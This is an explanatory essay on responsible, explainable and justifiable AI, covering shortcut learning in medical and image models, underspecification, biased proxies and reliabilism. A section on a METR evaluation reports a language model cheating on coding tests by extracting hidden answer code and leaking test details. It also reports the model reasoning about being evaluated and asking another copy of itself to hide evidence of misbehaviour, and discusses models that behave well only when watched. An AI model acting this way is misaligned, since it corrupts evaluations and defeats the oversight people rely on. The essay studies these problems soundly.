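"Responsible AI" usually describes how people and organisations behave when they build, buy and use AI systems, whereas "explainable" and "justifiable" describe a system or its decisions. In the loan example, auditors found that the bank's records understated the incomes of people from one minority. Whether the bank acted responsibly depends on whether its staff checked the records before relying on them, whether anyone had the job of looking for such errors, and what the bank did once it knew about them. Neither a readable formula nor a good reason for refusing one applicant would answer these questions.

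People don't always keep to this usage. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023), a literature review, defines responsible AI as the field of applying ethics to the development and use of AI, which is a matter of conduct. But it also discusses the characteristics "that make AI responsible", such as fairness and robustness, which are properties of a system. The two are easy to confuse because building systems with good properties is much of what we expect of a responsible organisation. But an organisation's conduct doesn't fully determine the quality of its systems, since a careful bank can end up with a faulty model and a careless one can get a good model by luck.

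### What organisations ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes more sharply between conduct and systems in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework mostly uses "responsible" for practices and "trustworthy" for systems. It gives no one-line definition of responsible AI, but names human centricity, social responsibility and sustainability as the core concepts, and treats risk management as a key part of responsible development and use. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, "with harmful bias managed".

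The framework also lists tasks, one of which is to explain, validate and document the model and to interpret its output in context, to "inform responsible use and governance". The task for transparency and accountability is only to examine and document the risks. Another task is to set up ways for affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes. NIST therefore asks for explanation as well as documentation, but the explanation seems to be mainly for the people who run or oversee the system. The bank could complete the explanation task without telling a refused applicant anything about her score.

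A bank may have to choose between a more accurate model and one that its staff can understand. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, NIST says organisations should resolve such trade-offs in a way that is "both transparent and appropriately justifiable". This applies to the bank's choice of model and does not give an applicant the right to know why the bank refused her. NIST is now revising the framework, so this wording may change.

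NIST takes its definitions of responsibility from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). One ISO standard defines social responsibility as an organisation's responsibility for its impact on society and the environment "through transparent and ethical behavior". An ISO report describes professional responsibility as an approach that aims to make people who design, develop or deploy AI aware of their unusual influence over others. Neither definition mentions explaining an output, justifying a decision or keeping documents. Both describe a general attitude, and a bank could accept them and still not know what to put in its letter to the applicant.

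NIST takes its account of who has these responsibilities from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The OECD uses "AI actors" for everyone with an active role in the life of a system, including those who deploy or operate it. The bank is an AI actor even if it bought its model from another company, so it can't leave all the responsibility to the seller. The definition identifies who may have duties, but it contains no requirement to explain, justify or document anything.

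*The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) quotes Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, who wrote in 2016 that "we want not just intelligent machines but intelligible machines". Nadella thought people should know how the technology works and what its rules are. He was calling for explanation but not for justification, and his statement of what he wanted doesn't commit anyone to a particular procedure.

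The Asilomar principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, are more specific about when an explanation is needed. If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why. If an autonomous system takes part in a judicial decision, there should be a satisfactory explanation that a competent human authority can audit. Both principles, as Cheon reports them, call for explanations, but an investigation after the event could satisfy the one about harm.

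### Transparency and accountability

"Transparency" can mean anything from access to information to a full defence of a decision. NIST defines it as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. NIST separates transparency, which can show "what happened", from explainability, which can show "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability, which can show "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user.

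In the loan example, the "what" is that the model gave the applicant a score of 0.8 and recommended refusal. The "how" is the way the model turned her income and defaults into that score. The "why", in NIST's sense, is that 0.8 means an estimated 80% chance of default, which is above the bank's threshold. NIST (2021) had already argued, drawing on research in experimental psychology, that interpretability and explainability are distinct requirements. But NIST's "interpretability" differs from Rudin's, because a loan officer can know exactly what a score of 0.8 means for the bank even when it comes from a neural network that nobody can read.

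The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, defines transparency much more broadly in *Transparency and Explainability*, its guide for teams that build AI systems. The guide starts from two everyday meanings of the word. An object is transparent if we can see through it, and a process is transparent if it is open to inspection and people can clearly justify and explain it. AI has to be transparent in both senses. It must be interpretable, so that people can know how and why a model behaved as it did in a particular context. It must also be justifiable, which means the team can show that the design process and the resulting decision are sustainable, safe, fair and "driven by responsibly managed data".

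The institute's account of explanation is just as broad. It distinguishes outcome-based explanations, which give the reasoning behind a particular result in plain language, from process-based ones, which show that the team followed good practice throughout. One of its six types, the "responsibility explanation", covers who was involved in developing and managing the model, who is accountable at each stage, and whom to contact for a human review. If the bank gave the applicant the name of the manager who approved the model and a telephone number for appeals, this would count as part of an explanation, even though it wouldn't show how the model reached her score.

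By contrast, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, treat transparency and justifiability as competing concepts. They define algorithmic transparency as the openness of an algorithm's inner workings to human scrutiny, and justifiability as its ability to give people an understanding of why its decision is correct. They argue that justifiability serves goals such as fair procedure and the ability to contest decisions better than transparency does. This comparison would be strange under the Turing Institute's definition, which makes justifiability half of transparency. A bank that promises "transparent AI" may therefore be promising to open its model to inspection, to defend its decisions, or both.

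Accountability is easier to place, since it mainly concerns people. In the European Parliament report that Tajouri and colleagues summarise, it is an obligation to give justifications for decisions, with the possibility of sanctions if the justifications are inadequate. The definition comes from the political ideal of public reason, on which justifications should rest on standards that every member of a democratic society could reasonably accept. This makes accountability more demanding than either a published name or a published reason. Somebody has to be able to judge the reason and impose a penalty for a bad one. (The report's definition covers "an agent or system", but it is hard to see what a sanction against a credit model would be.)

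NIST holds that accountability depends on transparency. For example, a loan applicant who doesn't know that a model scored her can hardly challenge its use. But a person can be accountable for a system without being able to explain it. A bank's managers may have to answer for a model they can't explain, and its opacity may be a poor defence if they chose to buy it.

### Does responsible AI require explainable AI?

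Many writers treat explainability as one component of responsible AI, often citing a 2020 survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* says the survey covers explainable AI at length, then discusses responsible AI as a separate but related topic, noting briefly that explainability could support transparency and fairness. NIST's list of characteristics also treats explainability as one component among several. On this view, a bank that can't explain its model falls short in one respect, however well it does in others.

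*Explainable AI is Responsible AI* makes the stronger claim that explainability is the foundation of the other components, which it lists as fairness, robustness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety. For each, it collects studies in which researchers used or adapted explanation methods. To improve fairness, for instance, an engineer might use SHAP to see whether postcodes raise the scores of applicants from one ethnic group, and remove postcodes from the model if they do. The same method might also help with safety if it exposes a feature that the model should not rely on.

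But if explainability were the foundation, an organisation could not achieve the other components without it, and the review mostly shows only that explanations can be useful. Auditors can compare refusal rates and repayments across groups without an explanation of how the model works. The case is weaker still for privacy, because the review claims only that explanation methods can be combined with techniques that protect personal data, which doesn't show that privacy depends on explanation. NIST's diagram of trustworthy AI has validity and reliability at the base, with accountability and transparency in a box alongside all the other characteristics.

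NIST gives some support to a more modest version of the claim. It says that a transparent system may be inaccurate or unfair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is accurate and fair, especially as complex systems change over time. On this reasoning, explanations matter because they help people check for other properties, such as accuracy and fairness, and their importance depends on what other checks are available.

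Babic and colleagues reject both positions, holding that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for the ethical use of AI or for trust in it. One of their cases is a neural network that researchers at Stanford University trained on health records to predict whether a patient would die within 3 to 12 months. A doctor with such a prediction must decide whether to tell the patient, who may not want to know and whose remaining life the news could disrupt. An explanation of how the network made the prediction would not help her decide.

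This is a good argument that explanation is not sufficient. It is less useful for deciding whether explanation is necessary, because the hospital may have to settle more than one question. Before anyone considers telling the patient, the doctor needs reasons to think the prediction is accurate, and it is still an open question whether test results alone can provide them.

Babic and colleagues also imagine a simple, fully readable algorithm for allocating organs. It weighs all the accepted factors properly, but it also cuts a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Their point is that understanding a system is not sufficient for trusting it, since anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less. Yet reading the algorithm exposed the rule about cars, which might have gone unnoticed for years in a black box, particularly if nobody thought to compare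 patients by the cars they drove. A hospital that wanted to act responsibly might therefore look for an explanation.

People who call explainability a component of responsible AI can accept much of this, since a component need not be sufficient on its own. But they disagree with Babic and colleagues about whether an organisation can do without explainability. NIST describes accurate but opaque systems as undesirable, whereas Babic and colleagues would trust a system that nobody can readily understand if it is reliable and justifiable.

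Babic and colleagues connect justification with responsibility by holding that the people responsible for an unjustified algorithmic decision are blameworthy. This fits the idea that the bank, not its model, has to answer for a refusal, but it seems too strong as a general rule. If the bank had tested its income records with the best available methods and the tests had missed the error, we might conclude that its refusals were unjustified and that it owed the applicants a remedy, without blaming the staff who ran the tests.

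### The principle of explicability

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues tried to bring several of these terms under one principle, which they called "explicability". As Cheon describes it, explicability combines intelligibility, which concerns how a system works, with accountability, which concerns who is responsible for the way it works. Floridi and Cowls found that guidelines on AI ethics also share the four principles of medical ethics, which are to do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy and be just.

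Cheon finds wide agreement that explicability matters, but only when the principle is loosely defined. It is unsettled whether explicability is a strict requirement or a recommendation, whether it is meant to support trust or human control, who should receive explanations, and what kind they should get.

He proposes that explicability is a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier consideration overrides it. The duty arises only where the use of an algorithm is morally significant. A bank that uses an algorithm to assess people has this duty, but nobody thinks the makers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, had one. The duty falls most directly on developers, because only they can make a model explicable. Organisations that order a model must have the developers make it explicable, and regulators must ensure that this happens.

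People disagree about who should receive explanations partly because they disagree about what explanations are for. Scott Robbins thinks they should go to the person using the algorithm, because she is the one who can accept or overrule its output. A loan applicant who learns that the model rejected her for a high ratio of debt to income may not know whether that is a proper ground for refusal, but a loan officer should. Cheon replies that explicability has two purposes, control and making sure that the applicant's trust is warranted, so both the officer and the applicant should receive explanations, even if the applicant needs more information to judge them.

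Cheon's idea of trust also explains why responsibility belongs to people. To be trustworthy, someone must be competent and treat others' reliance on her as a reason to do what they expect. A credit model can be competent, but it can't treat anyone's reliance on it as a reason to act. An applicant who trusts the model is therefore trusting a larger arrangement that includes the model's designers, the bank and the rules they work under.

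His argument that such trust requires explicability is less secure. He accepts that people can rightly trust a pill whose mechanism nobody knows, if tests have shown it to be safe and effective and people know when to take it. He thinks algorithms that judge people are different, because applicants expect a fair process as well as a good result, and nobody can tell whether an opaque process was fair. But if outside tests could establish fairness well enough, a credit model would be more like the pill, and by Cheon's own reasoning there would be less need to explain it.

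### The terms side by side

The table uses "interpretable" in Rudin's sense and "transparent" in the narrower sense of available information.

| Term | What it describes | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable | A system whose outputs someone can account for | How did the system reach this output? |
| Interpretable | A model simple enough to follow directly | Can a person follow the model itself? |
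| Transparent | The information available about a system | What can people find out about the system and what it did? |
| Accountable | The people and organisations behind a system | Who must answer for the decision, and what happens if the answer is inadequate? |
| Justifiable | A decision, or the use of a system | Are there good enough reasons for it? |
| Responsible | The conduct of those who build and use a system | Did they take proper care over its effects on people? |

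## Can a system perform well for the wrong reasons?

Many people want explanations because they worry that a system can score well in tests by relying on something that will fail its users later. The bank's postcode model was one example. Many rules can fit the same data, and a computer may learn any of them. Rules that give the same answers on the test cases get the same score but can give different answers on new cases, so these people argue that somebody has to look at how the system reaches its answers.

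The steps before the conclusion don't fully support it. They show that a test score isn't enough, but people might discover a bad rule by other means, such as a different kind of test. How far a real case supports the argument therefore depends on how people found the fault.

### A model that reads a mark

Suppose Hospital A has a portable scanner that it uses mainly for patients too ill to move, and this scanner prints a small mark in the corner of each image. In 95% of the hospital's scans, either the patient is ill and the mark is present, or the patient is healthy and the mark is absent. A company trains a model on these scans. The model learns to report disease whenever the mark is present and to ignore the rest of the image. When the company tests it on 1,000 scans held back from training, the model gets 950 right.

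At Hospital B, the mark has nothing to do with disease, and half of the patients are ill. Say that 300 of 1,000 scans there carry the mark. Half of those 300 patients are ill, so the model is right about 150 of them. Half of the 700 patients without the mark are healthy, so it is right about 350 of them:

(150 + 350) / 1,000 = 50%

The number of marked scans makes no difference to this result, and the hospital could do as well by tossing a coin.

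Suppose a rival company's model examines the lungs and also gets 95% of Hospital A's scans right. If the disease looks the same at Hospital B, this model will score about 95% there too. As with the bank's two models, testing both hospital models on more scans from Hospital A would not reveal the difference between them.

The mark is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training and test data but has no stable connection with what people want the system to detect. An engineer could find it with a post hoc method that shows which part of the image affects the output, or by testing the model at Hospital B, which requires no knowledge of how the model works.

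Researchers often call the use of shortcuts "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans had learned to rely on his questioners' subtle facial expressions and couldn't answer when he could not see a face. People could discover this by changing the conditions, without studying the horse's brain.

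### Equally accurate models that differ

Researchers can check whether many rules fit the same data by training the same model repeatedly and changing only something that should not matter. Training usually starts from random parameters, so they can change the random numbers and keep everything else fixed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) did this for several kinds of system in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure "underspecified" if it can produce many models that perform about equally well on held-out data.

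One of the systems detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The team made ten versions that differed only in the random numbers used to start the final stage of training. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of photographs (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain this. The team also checked how closely two of the versions' risk estimates matched the actual rate of disease. The results were nearly identical for the four familiar types of camera but differed markedly for the new type.

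The variation was easier to see in fifty copies of a standard image classifier. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was at best a weak predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones.

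D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in language models. They made a hundred versions of a model that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and all of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then tested the versions on sentences where the wording settles the answer but a stereotype about men's and women's jobs might interfere. They measured how closely each version's gender associations for occupations followed the real share of women in those occupations. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so versions with almost the same score relied on the stereotype to very different degrees.

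These experiments are good evidence that models with equal scores can follow different rules. But the researchers exposed the differences with new test data, without needing to know what each retinal model was doing. They mainly recommend testing models explicitly for the behaviour people need from them. So the study supports the premises of the argument for explanation more strongly than the conclusion that explanations are needed.

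D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from cases in which the best available rule for the training data includes the shortcut. They cite a skin cancer model that relied heavily on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which might have used information missing from the photograph, so a model would have to use the ink to get the highest possible score. Retraining with different random numbers, which might produce a better retinal model, would not have stopped the skin cancer model from relying on the ink.

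### Horses and source tags

In another case, researchers did find the shortcut by using an explanation method. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers, a neural network and an older model called a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 pictures. The network was better overall, but the two were nearly equal on horses, with an average precision of 81.60 for the network and 80.45 for the older classifier. Average precision is higher the more consistently a model ranks pictures of horses above other pictures.

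The team examined both with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards from the model's output through its calculations. At each step, it divides the output among the parts that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share. As with SHAP, the shares add up to the output. The team then coloured each pixel by its share to make a heatmap.

The pixels with the largest shares were on the horse and rider for the network, but mostly in the lower left corner for the older classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag there giving their source. When the team cut out the tag, the older classifier's score for "horse" dropped significantly, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from car to horse.

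This case gives post hoc explanation the most direct support of all these cases. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags. The test pictures had them too, so using the tags raised the classifier's score on the standard test. Researchers confirmed the fault by cutting and pasting the tags, but nobody had a reason to try that experiment until the heatmaps drew attention to that corner.

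The neural network had a shortcut of its own. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue borders that the engineers had added to make the pictures square. The team missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all twenty categories in the collection. They found it only when they used a program to sort the heatmaps into groups, and they confirmed it by changing the borders. This example does not settle whether people can rely on such methods to find faults in general.

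### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported models that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models in the same way and tested them on X-rays from elsewhere. As with the published models, the training images of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources. The 408 images of infected patients were from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 images of uninfected patients were from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering, therefore separated the two groups perfectly.

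DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen infected patient a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources but only 0.76 on images from Spanish hospitals, so the models lost about half their advantage over guessing. The team also trained models on the Spanish images, which they had expected to contain fewer shortcuts because they all came from one region. Those models did no better, with an AUC of 0.995 on Spanish images and 0.70 on images from the original sources.

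So the first clear sign of the fault came from new data, not from an explanation. The team then used heatmaps to find out what had gone wrong. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the edges of the image or the letters marking the patient's left or right side. To test whether the letters affected the model's output, the researchers swapped them between an image of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. The model's estimated probability of infection rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the uninfected patient. For the infected patient it fell only from over 99.9% to about 99%, so the model must have been using other features as well. Both changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size.

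DeGrave and colleagues also argue that testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. Neural networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at both new and familiar hospitals. If infected patients were more often men in both places, a model could score better in both by recognising sex, without detecting disease. The same applies to how patients were positioned for the X-ray. The team's models did use positioning, and it differed in similar ways across the two sets of data. Part of the 0.76 may therefore also have come from shortcuts. The team concludes that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics.

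This is a better argument for explanations than the fall in performance, because testing elsewhere, the usual remedy, would not reveal these faults. Other checks might still reveal them. Someone who suspects that a model uses patients' sex, for example, can compare its results for infected and uninfected women without needing an explanation. Explanations are most useful when nobody has thought of the right comparison.

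Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone relies on a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detectives", models that check for one property of the images, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate infected from uninfected patients by that property, a diagnostic model trained on the same images could too. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals.

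That result suggests that how people collect the images matters a good deal. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports a similar point from Janizek, whose team eventually audited hundreds of models. He said that changing the type of model had a limited effect, while better data had a sizeable one. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out that more data of the same kind may not help, and names shortcuts as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models. This work covers COVID-19 X-rays, and mostly the kind of models researchers built in 2020, so it does not show how common shortcuts are in the medical systems hospitals use now.

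### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a weight. The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

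The pattern in the data was real because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home, where their risk would have been much higher.

A test at another hospital would probably not have exposed this fault. If doctors there also sent asthma patients to intensive care, their records would contain the same pattern, and the model would have scored well on them. Its predictions would go wrong only if doctors relied on them and withheld the intensive care that had kept these patients' risk low. This fault is more troubling than that of the X-ray models, whose performance fell noticeably on new data.

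People found the fault because one of the models was readable and they knew enough medicine to see that the rule was absurd. Nobody found the rule by examining the neural networks. Caruana and colleagues write that if the rule-based program had learned it, the networks "certainly" had too. This is only an inference, though a reasonable one, since the pattern made predictions on this data more accurate. The case therefore supports interpretable models more directly than it supports post hoc explanations of black boxes.

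The researchers could have repaired the networks, for instance by retraining them without asthma patients, but they rejected them because nobody knew what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received intensive treatment, for example, a network might have rated them low-risk too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but anyone could correct that mistake by changing one weight.

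Later work gave some support to this caution. Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of the patients with a newer kind of readable model. It adds up separate contributions to risk from each of 46 facts about the patient and from a few pairs of facts, and a doctor can see each contribution as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk. The team suspected the same cause, that such patients get earlier or more aggressive care.

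A talk on the same work, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the 1990s program had not learned any rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the team did not know about those patterns. If they had corrected the networks for asthma and put them into use, the other faults might have remained. A readable model can show people what is in the data, but it may not reveal everything another model has learned from the same data.

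### The wrong target

A system can also go wrong because its developers chose the wrong thing for it to predict, even if it predicts that thing accurately. American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients who would benefit from extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one that affected millions of patients. It was meant to identify people with complex health needs, but it used the predicted cost of their care as a proxy (a measurable substitute) for those needs.

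The proxy seems sensible, since sick people generally cost more to treat. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, because access to care was unequal. Figures for the 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients in the study give a rough idea of the difference. Black patients had an average of 1.90 active illnesses and cost $8,442 a year, while white patients had 1.20 and cost $7,540. That comes to about $4,400 per illness for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients. (This is a crude comparison, because some illnesses cost much more than others.)

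The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

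A model that uses the scanner mark as a shortcut fails at its own task when it moves to Hospital B, but a model that predicts costs could succeed at its task in every hospital and still direct help away from people who need it. Testing it on new patients would not expose the problem if the testers again compared its predictions with costs.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by auditing outcomes. They had unusually extensive data, including the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, so they could compare patients of different races who had the same score. An explanation of an individual score would have helped little. It might have listed a patient's past hospital visits and prescriptions, and it could have accurately described why the algorithm predicted high costs for her. To see the problem, people had to know what the algorithm was predicting and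 ask whether that was the right thing to predict. The case is good evidence that high performance can be misleading, but it does little to show that people need explanations of a model's internal workings.

### Passing the test by other means

A model can also raise its score by exploiting the test. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a neural network that played an Atari pinball game better than humans do. Heatmaps showed that it ignored the flippers. It had learned to nudge the table so that the ball rolled over a scoring switch repeatedly, but never hard enough to incur the game's penalty. The game allowed this, but on a real pinball table it would soon have ended play. The researchers say an observer could have worked this out by watching, but it would have taken many more games.

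When a current language model performs well for the wrong reasons, its score can be almost impossible to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its results for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. It was trying to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test had over 100 coding tasks, some of which take people minutes and others a whole day.

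METR detected cheating in the model more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests used to judge its work.

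The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can reliably measure |

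Counting a cheating attempt as a failure could make the estimate too low, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, and discarding cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three resulting estimates as robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing systems.

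The final score clearly isn't enough here, because its meaning depends on how the model passed each task. But the case may not show a need for explanations. METR had access to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers, but does not state in its post how the testers detected each attempt. They might have caught some of the cheating by reading the submitted code. A tester may need only a record of what the model did to disqualify an attempt, not an account of why its network produced those actions.

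The problem is harder if a model can tell when it is being tested. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment. It doesn't report how often this happened or whether it changed the scores. But signs of a test could work the same way as the mark on Hospital A's scans. A model that obeyed the rules only when those signs were present would have an excellent test record, and more tests would expose it only if they looked like ordinary use.

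The openness of this model's misbehaviour partly reassured METR. OpenAI had monitored its own use of the model extensively and told METR about incidents, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had also avoided training against the model's written reasoning, since this could have encouraged the model to hide its intentions there. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because those models might have learned to evade detection. METR believes a traditional evaluation before release couldn't check for this, since the evaluators would need deep access to internal systems. That is a reason to look beyond test scores, although the safeguards METR credits are monitoring and the model's written reasoning, not methods such as LIME or SHAP.

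## Is good performance enough without an explanation?

Some people accept that test scores can be misleading but think the remedy is better testing. They would test a system at new hospitals and on different groups of people, and run trials comparing it with whatever people use now. If the system keeps doing well, they see no need to ask how it works.

Some philosophers go further and doubt that there is a "black box problem". They argue that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning for algorithms, so an engineer who has to make a system interpretable doesn't know what to build. It may be more useful to start from the worries behind the demand for interpretability, for example that a system will fail in real use or that it discriminates against a minority. A bank can test its system for both directly, and an explanation would be only one more way to check.

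### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Medicine is the usual precedent for relying on something that works without knowing how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US), which people have trusted for decades although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. *Paracetamol*, a history of the drug, describes a succession of conflicting hypotheses. Work in the early 1970s suggested that the drug blocked the central nervous system's production of prostaglandins, which are involved in pain and fever. Scientists then proposed a specific target, an enzyme called COX-3, but later studies largely failed to confirm that it mattered in humans. More recent evidence points to a network of pathways instead of a single target.

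Babic and colleagues think that people trust such drugs mainly because of the institutions that test and approve them. People would not trust a drug approved by the US Food and Drug Administration if they believed the agency had no interest in patients' safety. So the analogy supports doing without an explanation of the mechanism when someone competent and honest has collected the evidence. A company that tests its own credit model and publishes the result does not clearly meet that condition.

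Plausible explanations have also led to harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people were developing more lung cancer, and dying at a higher rate, than the control group. Requiring a plausible explanation before treatment would not have protected patients in either case.

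People who reason this way think the asthma rule in the pneumonia case was a good prediction that a hospital might have used for the wrong task. They would approve a model only for the specific task on which people have tested it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. This would have kept the pneumonia model out of admissions until it had been through a trial there. But such a trial might have exposed the fault by sending some asthma patients home, whereas a doctor could see it by reading the rule.

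A good record in one use may not carry over to another. Paracetamol's long record with headaches, for example, does not show whether it relieves cancer pain. *Paracetamol and NSAIDs in Cancer Pain Management* reports that a 2017 review found only three studies of the drug for cancer pain, with 122 participants in total. All the participants were also taking strong opioids, and it was unclear whether paracetamol gave them any further relief.

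If accuracy saves lives, a preference for simpler models can cost lives. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that this preference is a "lethal prejudice". Its reply is that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build one. Suppose doctors are right in 80% of cases on their own. A black box is right in 95%, but they follow it only half the time, whatever the case. A readable model is right in 90%, and they always follow it. With the black box, the doctors are right in

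0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%

of cases, so the readable model gives better results. But this is still an argument from performance. A trial could measure how well doctors do with each system, and the advantage would disappear if they learned to follow the black box.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, support the case for relying on performance with reliabilism, a theory of knowledge. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't describe the process. For example, a child who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing it is there, although she knows nothing about optics. Durán and Jongsma imagine an AI system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Under their account, computational reliabilism, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if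 the algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time.

The staff then need a way to tell whether the algorithm is reliable. Durán and Jongsma take four kinds of evidence from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can check the program's answers against known solutions and experimental data, and test whether a result reflects a core feature of the model or only a poor simplification. They can also consider how well similar methods have worked before and ask experts to judge the results. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends this list and sorts the evidence into three types. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

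| Type of evidence | What it covers | For the chemotherapy program |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | How developers handled the data, built the program and tested it | Its doses agree with records of patients whose treatment went well |
| Scientific practice | Whether the program fits established knowledge and draws on the right experts | Cancer specialists agree that it takes account of kidney function |
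| Social scrutiny | Debate, repeated tests, and acceptance or rejection by others | Other hospitals repeat the tests and publish the failures |

Durán calls an algorithm reliable if it would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up, so a good record is not enough. He illustrates the difference with a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to recognise criminals from their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people without convictions and the rest of people wanted for or convicted of crimes. The network's AUC was 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that it was right about 95% of the time, but AUC measures how well a model ranks people, not how often it classifies them correctly. To check that the network was not just memorising photographs, Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, and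 its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing.

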